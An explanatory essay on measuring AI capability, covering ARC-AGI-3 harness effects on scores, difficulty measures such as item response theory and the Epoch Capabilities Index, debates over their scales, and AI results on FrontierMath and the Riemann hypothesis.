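A harness is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, its memory and the rules for how it interacts with the problem. ARC Prize at first refused to report official scores with any harness built for the games, because such a harness may contain its designers' solutions. Results on the public games support this concern. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of these games, then tested the harnesses on the others. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

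The 97.1% result also convinced the foundation that the models could perceive the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that perception matters more than planning on this benchmark. The result doesn't settle the question, because the harness let the model write code to extract information from earlier frames, which may have made up for poor perception.

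But the official set-up wasn't neutral either. OpenAI examined it in July 2026, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The model normally reasons in private before it answers, and the set-up discarded that reasoning after every move. The model could still see a record of its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the set-up also dropped the oldest part. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 40 frames at most.

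OpenAI turned on two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it under two set-ups on the semi-private games, which it shares only with the models it tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the common set-up the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

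| Model and games | Standard harness | With reasoning kept and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official leaderboard | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the adapter and Standard conditions. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison. The article also reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best Standard score.

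TNW's headline goes too far. The same two settings took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3% on easier games, so most of the remaining gap to 99.9% must come from the newer model. The official score on the Standard harness also rose, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for the newer model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a complaint that Astra's record scores depended on "heavy prompt optimization", but ARC Prize describes the adapter as a change to the model's memory, which isn't the same as coaching it on the games.

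The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% shows that the score depends on the harness as well as the model. The Standard harness tests more than learning a new game, because the model also has to decide what to write down before it forgets its own reasoning. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to cope with that, and a common set-up makes the Standard harness fairer for comparing models from different companies. The adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, because the people who set the baseline kept their memories from one move to the next.

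### Novel to whom

Whether a puzzle is new depends on what the solver has already seen. Outsiders can't check this for a language model because AI companies don't publish their training data. Two models may get the same score on a puzzle that is new to one and familiar to the other. By Chollet's definition, they would then have equal skill but different levels of intelligence.

Keeping the test puzzles secret helps, but *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can still train a model for them without seeing them. The model writes new puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the answers automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the secret puzzles probably resemble something in the training data, so the model has little left to work out. In the toy example's table, training has moved the test from the bottom row toward the top one, although the test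 itself hasn't changed.

The foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the developers intended it. Its evidence is a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the puzzles as grids of digits, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. This strongly suggests that ARC puzzles were in the model's training data, but it doesn't show how much they helped.

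For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the 25 public ones, as well as harder, and published far fewer examples. That should make training on look-alike games less effective, but the format has been public since a preview in July 2025, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many similar games Astra had practised on. Keeping the games private also limits research. *Schema* (2026), which proposes a way for AI agents to discover the rules of unknown games, tests its method on the public games because the private ones aren't available for general academic use. ARC Prize doesn't consider scores on the public games a valid measure of progress toward AGI.

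People may also be better prepared than the comparison assumes. The designers avoided resemblances to existing video games, but many of the testers must have played video games and may have learned from them to look for a goal, test each key and expect later levels to build on earlier ones.

### What a score costs

Chollet's formula adjusts for priors and experience but not for computing, so a system can also improve its score by using more computing on each task. In the 2025 competition, which tightly limited computing, the winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $0.20 per task, according to ARC Prize. It is hard to rank that result against a higher score that costs a hundred times as much, so ARC Prize plots scores against cost.

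On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, so Astra cost roughly 27 times as much. The comparison is rough, since most of the human fee pays for people's time and willingness to take a test. Astra used fewer moves than people to learn the games but much more money, so whether it learned more efficiently depends on whether efficiency is measured in moves or money.

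Higher spending didn't always bring a higher score. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort, at a cost of $26,098, but only 35.2% with no reasoning effort, at a cost of $49,791. A plausible reason is that more reasoning before each move avoids many wasted moves, and every move costs money. Oddly, Astra scored only 17.5% at low effort, which is worse than with none.

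### From 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months

Before scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose, Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement on the test would represent real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. He deserves credit for committing himself in advance. The scores then improved about as rapidly as they could have.

The way Astra won also supports this reading. ARC Prize had expected even an AI that solved the games to need many more moves than people. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order, using a compact notation it invented as it played. This looks much more like working out the rules than stumbling on a solution. By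 contrast, the two best entries in the 2025 preview competition mostly tried as many actions as possible, and scored 12.58% and 6.71%.

The opposing view is that Astra mastered one puzzle format. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports competitive results on earlier ARC tests from networks with only 7 million parameters and no prior training on other material. Such a network is thousands of times smaller than a typical language model and can't hold a conversation, so doing well on coloured grids doesn't require general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 is more varied, but ARC Prize describes its scope and format as tightly bounded, with fixed, closed-ended mechanics and goals. A player who has learned that every game has a hidden goal, a few reliable rules and a solution already knows a lot about the next game.

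The starting point was also misleadingly low. Models scored below 1% in the spring partly because the set-up kept discarding their reasoning, so the rise from 0.5% to 99.9% reflects both better models and better memory. The rise to 62.7% on the Standard harness is still enormous, and it is the safer measure of progress between models.

The evidence favours real progress over a trick, because Astra is a general model and the private games were designed to differ from anything public. How far that progress extends beyond grid games is much less certain. A better check would be to give the same model a test in an unfamiliar format before any developer could prepare for it. ARC-AGI-3 was such a test when it came out, and nearly all the models that had done well on the older puzzles failed it, though partly because of their poor memory.

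OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people may later say AGI arrived with "about this model". ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress toward generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. Its definition of AGI requires a system to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, and the test's 55 games cover very few of those skills. For its next tests, ARC Prize is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Neither has a fixed goal, so counting the moves to a win will no longer be enough.

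## Difficulty as the share of solvers who fail

Researchers can rank problems by difficulty without knowing what makes them hard if they give the problems to a group of solvers and count how many fail each one. If 30% of a class misses one question and 80% misses another, the second is harder for that class. This method works as well for chemistry as for Latin.

### Keeping the questions that models get wrong

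The crudest version of this measure keeps only the questions that current AI systems fail. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam* this way because leading language models already scored above 90% on popular academic tests. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes. They first tried each question on several leading models, and it went forward only if the models got it wrong or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. After more than 70,000 attempts, there were about 13,000 questions that the models had failed. Experts then reviewed these, and the final benchmark has 2,500.

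One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires identifying the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew, and many others are advanced mathematics. An anatomist might know the hummingbird answer at once, while a mathematician might need hours for a proof. The filter doesn't distinguish obscure facts from difficult arguments, since the models failed at both.

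In the first tests, GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%, and o3-mini got 13.4% on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were "partially by design". Scores were above zero partly because a model's answers vary between attempts. A model that gets a question right one time in five still has an 80% chance of missing it on a single try. They warn that small changes near zero don't indicate much progress. Grok 2 beat GPT-4o by 0.3 percentage points, which is seven or eight questions out of 2,500.

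A filter like this also biases the benchmark against the models used for filtering. Suppose models A and B each correctly answer a random half of 1,000 questions. If the designers discard every question that A answers correctly, 500 remain, on which A scores zero and B about 50%, although the two are equally able. Some of the early rise in scores on a filtered benchmark may therefore occur because new models fail on different questions, rather than because they are more able.

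Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. *Watson & Holmes* (February 2026) reports that the top model on the public leaderboard had reached about 38%. Progress was slower than Phan and colleagues had suggested, but the score was still several times the first ones, on a test whose questions had all been too hard for the models used to filter them. In a filtered benchmark, "hard" means hard for the models available when the designers ran the filter. If they had run it a year later, they would have kept different questions, and a score of 38% would have meant something different.

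### Item response theory

Psychologists use item response theory to separate the difficulty of a problem from the ability of the people who happened to attempt it. The usual formula for the probability P that a solver succeeds is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the solver's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the problem separates weaker solvers from stronger ones. With a slope of 1, a solver of ability 2 has an 88% chance of solving a problem of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 2 and a 12% chance at difficulty 4. With a slope of 2, the chances are 98%, 50% and 2%.

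METR's time-horizon curve has the same form as the one in item response theory, but METR sets each task's difficulty in advance, from how long the task takes humans. Item response theory estimates abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values whose predicted chances of success best match the table of results. This estimate takes into account who failed as well as how many, so a problem that only weak solvers fail gets a low difficulty even if the table contains many of them.

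The formula also shows which problems are worth using. Statisticians measure the information in a result as a² × P × (1 − P), which is greatest when the solver is as likely to succeed as to fail. With a slope of 1, that is 0.25 for a problem at the solver's level and 0.018 for one that is four units too easy or too hard, so it takes about 14 of the latter to give as much information as one of the former. Humanity's Last Exam was therefore a poor way to compare models when it was released, and became a better one as scores rose.

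Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, use the same principle to explain why a fixed benchmark becomes less useful as models improve. Fewer of its questions remain near the models' level, and those that do tend to be ones that only a few experts could have written. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the cost of replacing such questions rises at an increasing rate. They mostly assume this in their model rather than prove it, though they also report that people with this kind of judgment earn more on one company's platform.

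The estimates still depend on which solvers are in the table. For example, suppose a coding problem and a photo problem both have a slope of 1, and two families of models both have an average ability of 0. Models in the first family solve the coding problem 80% of the time and the photo problem 20% of the time. In the second family, these rates are reversed.

| Models in the table | Difficulty of the coding problem | Difficulty of the photo problem |
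|---|---|---|
| First family only | −1.39 | 1.39 |
| Second family only | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| Both in equal numbers | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the two problems appear equally hard, but they aren't equally hard for either family. Item response theory can correct for solvers who are unusually strong or weak, but only if all solvers find the same problems hard.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI applies a similar method to whole benchmarks, to compare models that never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how it works. They treat each benchmark as a single problem and the model's percentage score as the chance of success:

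score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose an old model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a medium one, while a new model scores 88% on the medium benchmark and 50% on a hard one. Assume all slopes are 1 and set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0. The old model's 88% puts its capability at 2, and its 50% puts the medium benchmark's difficulty at 2. By the same reasoning, the new model's capability and the hard benchmark's difficulty are both 4. These values predict, without further testing, that the new model would score 98% on the easy benchmark and the old model 12% on the hard one.

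In practice the slopes are unknown too, and the computer has to estimate everything at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, covering only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with fewer than four scores.

The zero and the unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues gave a common-sense test called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI rescaled the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. These are some of the values that Epoch AI published in 2026:

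| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | set by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | set by definition |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that Astra then set a new record, which Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the model lists as 167. The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely, so the index doesn't really show which is better.

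The values also depend on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. They also found that Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Adding more coding tests would probably raise Claude's position. Anthropic has its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The values from that version aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation.

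The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is especially uncertain because nearly every model fails them. With a slope of 1, a benchmark on which a model scores 1% is 0.7 units harder than one on which it scores 2%, but a benchmark on which it scores 50% is only 0.04 units harder than one on which it scores 51%. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how hard the newest benchmarks are.

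### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI reports that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration in the earlier data by fitting two straight lines to the leading models' capabilities, with the meeting point selected by computer. The lines met in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that and 0.689 units a year after, 1.95 times as fast and just short of the doubling the researchers had set as their threshold.

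When they tested their method on artificial data with steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further study. METR's time horizons also began to double faster in 2024, by a similar factor, which makes the finding more believable if the two measures are independent.

Both results also assume that a unit of capability is the same amount everywhere on the scale. This assumption is the second premise of the argument from harder problems to AGI.

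### Order and equal steps

An ordinal scale gives only an order, while an interval scale also has equal steps. In degrees Celsius, for example, the change from 10 to 20 is as large as the change from 20 to 30. Three models released a year apart, each better than the one before, can be labeled in three ways that show why the difference matters.

| | First model | Second model | Third model | Progress looks |
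|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | steady |
| Second scale | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | explosive |
| Third scale | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | slower each year |

All three scales rank the models in the same order. If the tests establish only that order, nobody can tell from them whether progress was steady, explosive or slowing down.

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that there is no good y-axis for a graph of AI capability. A test score has to stand for the skill tested, and that skill has to stand for what people care about. Loose connections are usually enough to rank systems, but measuring how far apart they are requires very tight ones. Lewis compares this to football, where a faster runner is probably a better player, other things being equal, but nobody would measure a footballer's ability in metres per second.

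Lewis objects that the ECI's equal steps come from its formula. Under the logistic curve, two improvements are equal if they multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Going from 80% to 90% therefore takes twice as much added capability as going from 50% to 60%. If the curve were a straight line between 0% and 100%, the two improvements would be equal. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, and it fitted their data about as well as the logistic curve. Lewis considers this a relatively minor problem, because changing the curve would alter the gaps between individual models but not the overall picture.

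A more drastic relabelling is possible, though. Let A stand for exp(θ) and B for exp(b). With a slope of 1, the formula of item response theory becomes

P = A / (A + B)

The solver's ability of 2 becomes 7.4, and the problem difficulties of 0, 2 and 4 become 1, 7.4 and 54.6. The solver's chances of success are still 88%, 50% and 12%. The two scales always give the same predictions, so no test result could show which one has equal steps. A straight line on the first scale becomes an exponential curve on the second.

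### Replies to Lewis

Epoch AI, by contrast, describes the index's scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It acknowledges that other things people care about may not be linear in the index, but maintains that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. This is a reasonable convention, but nobody has measured impressiveness separately to check it.

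If every problem has the same slope, the unit of ability has a definite meaning in terms of odds, because one more unit multiplies a solver's odds of success by the same factor on every problem. Lewis accepts this for tests built that way but points out that the factor concerns answering test questions, which isn't the same as ability in the wider sense. This interpretation doesn't help the ECI much, because its benchmarks have different slopes. One extra unit multiplies the odds by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and by 7.4 on a benchmark with a slope of 2.

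I think the best reply comes from the history of temperature, which Lewis also discusses. Early thermometers used different liquids that expanded slightly differently, and one could have relabelled their degrees just as easily. Physicists eventually got a scale with meaningful steps by improving their instruments and theories together. AI researchers may get one too if capability follows a simple law. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation. This regularity is useful but far too loose to determine a scale, because in their estimates ten times as much computation added 0.41 units for Meta's first LLaMA models, 0.46 for LLaMA 2 and only 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1.

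Lewis has another explanation for the acceleration of 2024. Designers write benchmarks to separate current models, so the benchmarks change along with the models. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and so did many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the new tests favour what the new models do best, some of the apparent gain in general capability comes from a change in what the index measures. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. METR's original suite likewise combined very short tasks with longer ones, and its trend bends near the point where the two sets meet. The two measures may therefore share a distortion, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

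Ho and colleagues partly checked for this by refitting their model 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks left out. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64. A few odd benchmarks can't be responsible for the overall trend, but if most of the new benchmarks favour reasoning, so will most random selections of them. An acceleration in 2024 is still plausible, since training models to reason was a major change, but the claim that the rate of progress roughly doubled depends on the choice of scale.

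### Doublings of task length

Lewis shows that measuring capability by time horizon gives strange results, even though hours have a true zero and equal steps. METR's 50% horizon went from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out ten weeks later. Measured in hours, that one update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

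Counting doublings is more sensible. The update was then worth about 1.3 doublings, while the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 was worth more than six. But this means taking the logarithm of the hours, which is a choice that measuring in hours doesn't require. Lewis does so because the time people need probably grows exponentially with the difficulty of a task. If he is right, the exponential growth of time horizons reflects how human working time increases with difficulty, and the underlying ability may be rising steadily.

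The same progress can look linear on Epoch AI's ECI and exponential on METR's time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon grows about sevenfold each year. These doublings may not be equal steps in difficulty, since Nguyen and Fithian found that half-hour tasks were about as hard for AI systems as two-minute ones.

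### What can still be measured

Rankings stay the same under any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores, so they can be combined with dates to answer some questions about speed. For example, GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached GPT-5's level on Epoch AI's ECI eight months after GPT-5 came out. That lag would be the same if Epoch AI stretched one part of the scale and squeezed another, but it could change with a different set of benchmarks, because the models might then rank in a different order.

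Researchers can also compare progress with a past rate, as long as they state the scale. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line drawn through the leading models' results in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. That those models beat the predicted level is a fact about order, so it holds on any scale. METR can likewise report that time horizons double faster than they used to without claiming that ability itself has accelerated. Predicting when AGI will arrive also requires knowing what value on the scale corresponds to AGI, and the ECI has no such value and no maximum.

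A scale tied to an outcome has equal steps in that outcome. In chess, a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64% of the points available in their games, whether both are beginners or grandmasters. This works because winning games is most of what people mean by being good at chess. For AI in general, Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option, because people care about money and jobs directly. An extra billion dollars of revenue is the same amount anywhere on the graph, but a company can earn it through better marketing or a new office in Japan without changing its models.

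## Problems that are hard for people and problems that are hard for machines

The third premise of the argument from harder problems to AGI is that problems have the same order of difficulty for machines as for people. If this were true, one could test an AI system on only the hardest problems and, if it solved them, assume that it would solve the rest. Robotics researchers had reason to doubt this premise long before language models existed.

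### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made those skills so efficient that people use them without noticing. Abstract reasoning, by his estimate, is less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it, so a computer can surpass them without being very good. He expected the effort needed to build a skill into a machine to be roughly proportional to how long the skill had been evolving.

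The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox on a representative set of tasks. Sorting a short list is easy for both people and machines, and forecasting the economy ten years ahead is hard for both. AI researchers rarely discuss such tasks, so the ones that are easy for one and hard for the other stand out.

Language also fits the evolutionary explanation poorly. It is young by evolutionary standards, yet programmers struggled with it for decades, and then language models became fluent before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen. The supply of training data seems to explain this better. People have written trillions of words that a machine can learn from, but have recorded very little of what their hands feel when they fold a shirt. If this explanation is right, which tasks are hard for machines will change as companies collect more data.

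### Errors on easy questions

Moravec compared very different skills, but the premise might still hold within one kind of problem. For example, a system that can add 50-digit numbers might also be able to add four-digit ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this with five families of questions in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, rating each question from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people expected to fail it.

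| Family | What makes a question harder | Easier example | Harder example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | more carrying | 24427 + 7120 (35) | a 22-digit number plus a 20-digit one (99) |
| Anagrams | more letters | "efe" (18) | the scrambled letters of "acknowledgements" (97) |
| Geography: the largest city within some distance of another | a less well-known city | near Toronto (92) | near Akil (99.9) |
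| Science, multiple choice | human ratings of the question | what light does in a diamond (37) | the missing reagents in a reaction (99.97) |
| Transforming information | longer text and more changes | extract the domain from an email address (39) | list a patient's drugs alphabetically (65) |

The ratings are the expectations of participants, most of them non-experts, rather than measured failure rates. The researchers worded each question in 15 ways and gave the questions to 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models released between 2020 and 2023.

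On average, models did worse on questions that people expected to be harder, except for BLOOM models on addition. But hardly any questions were easy enough for users to rely on the answers. No LLaMA model got 60% right on even the easiest level of any family of questions, after allowing for lucky guesses. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. Science was the only subject in which it got nearly everything right up to medium difficulty. It might add two 50-digit numbers correctly and then get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong.

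Newer models declined to answer much less often than early ones and gave plausible wrong answers instead. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, including on questions they could see were difficult.

These results are dated, because none of the models used tools or long reasoning. A model that can run code has no trouble with 3913 + 92. When reasoning models appeared, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar failures by o1-preview, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and a collection of failures can't show how often a model fails. The distinction between average and guaranteed success is still useful, because human difficulty can predict a model's average success quite well while the model still makes mistakes on questions that nobody would think to check.

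### FrontierMath Tier 4

Mathematics is now the clearest case of AI systems solving problems that people find extremely hard. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote the 50 original Tier 4 problems, each meant as a short research project. Every problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, that a program can check and that is hard to guess. When Epoch AI released the tier in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5%, or two or three problems.

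In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, with 43 problems in Tier 4. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which suggests that such questions are hard even for the people who write them. A system that solves a problem correctly also loses the mark if the answer key is wrong.

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 problems in September 2026. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The best system of July 2025 had scored 5% on the original version, but the corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible to get right, that system would have scored only about 9% on the others.

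### From open problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Each Tier 4 problem came with an answer that its writer believed was correct. Epoch AI has also added open problems to FrontierMath, including some posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Open problems are a cleaner test in one respect, because no developer can have trained a model on a solution that didn't exist.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which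 the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. A month later OpenAI released 706 results at once and warned that those without a formal, computer-checked proof could contain errors.

One of the October results was the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the zeros of a function called the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker and states only that these zeros stay away from the edge of the region where they could lie. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who never expected to see even that proved in his lifetime.

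On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the full hypothesis with Claude. Instead of an ordinary paper, he published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A checking program confirms that every step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. People then have to check that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians care about, and that the code doesn't assume anything extra.

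The two organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, confirmed both points the next day. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, and separate programs checked the proof. The organisations' joint statement covers the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims a generalised version about a wider family of functions.

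Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that this version also covers the generalised hypothesis, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked it without finding an error. Andrew Sutherland of MIT's own checks were also favourable. The length of the first proof was only an upper bound on how long a proof has to be.

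The proof is almost certainly correct, but nobody fully understands it yet. Rubinstein's 265-page account of the ideas still has gaps. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Brian Conrad, a mathematician quoted in *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he didn't fully understand.

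The result doesn't measure Claude's ability alone, because Alpöge worked with it for about six weeks and steered it toward a promising approach. But he wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that he admits to a limited command of some of the mathematics involved. The same day, news came of a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for nearly 12 years without AI. Mathematicians are still checking Masullo's draft.

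Thezvi's weekly newsletter also lists a proof by Anthropic that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different, but it doesn't say who checked the proof.

### Easier work in other fields

Human judgements of difficulty were a poor guide to when these results would arrive. Terence Tao of UCLA had predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI would soon work through thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile, but he later speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

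Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest maths problems but struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. In that case the third premise would not hold across all fields, since it implies that a system that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis should do most office work easily.

There is some evidence for this. For example, METR found in 2025 that time horizons were much shorter for computer use than for software. In the same week as the shortened Riemann proof, thezvi quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had found it very hard to get the newest models to write good detective fiction. That is one person's experience, and good fiction is hard for people too, but far more people can write a decent detective story than can contribute to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

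Mathematics also has advantages that most work lacks. A problem can be stated completely in text, and Lean can reject a million failed attempts without anyone reading them. Whatever the reason for the system's success, it seems unsafe to infer from the proof that it can do easier work of another kind. It is much safer to infer that it can do easier mathematics, and this difference suggests a way to repair the premise.

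### Rating each problem on many demands

A tester can rate how much a problem demands of each of several abilities, instead of giving it a single level of difficulty. These made-up ratings illustrate the difference.

| | Mathematical knowledge | Logical reasoning | Understanding other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system's abilities | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Person's abilities | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Prove a new theorem | 4 | 5 | 0 |
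| Check a school algebra exercise | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Seat feuding relatives at a wedding | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose that a solver succeeds at a problem when each of its abilities is at least as high as the problem demands. A system can prove a theorem but can't make a seating plan, a person can do the reverse, and both can check an algebra exercise. The theorem demands at least as much of every ability as the exercise does, so any solver that can prove the theorem can also check the exercise. The theorem and the seating plan can't be ranked this way, because each demands more of some ability than the other does. The third premise is therefore safer if "harder" means at least as demanding of every ability.

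*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a working method called ADeLe. Eleven of its 18 scales are for broad abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a problem is and how long a fully competent person takes to solve it, with time on a logarithmic scale. ADeLe also uses a separate number for how hard the answer is to guess.

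Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a written description and three example problems for each level. The researchers used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 problems from 20 existing benchmarks against these descriptions, which produced 289,944 ratings. Five people also agreed on ratings for a sample of the problems, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers use only the problems that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the results and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant problems right. Copying the hardest of those problems 500 times would lower that average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

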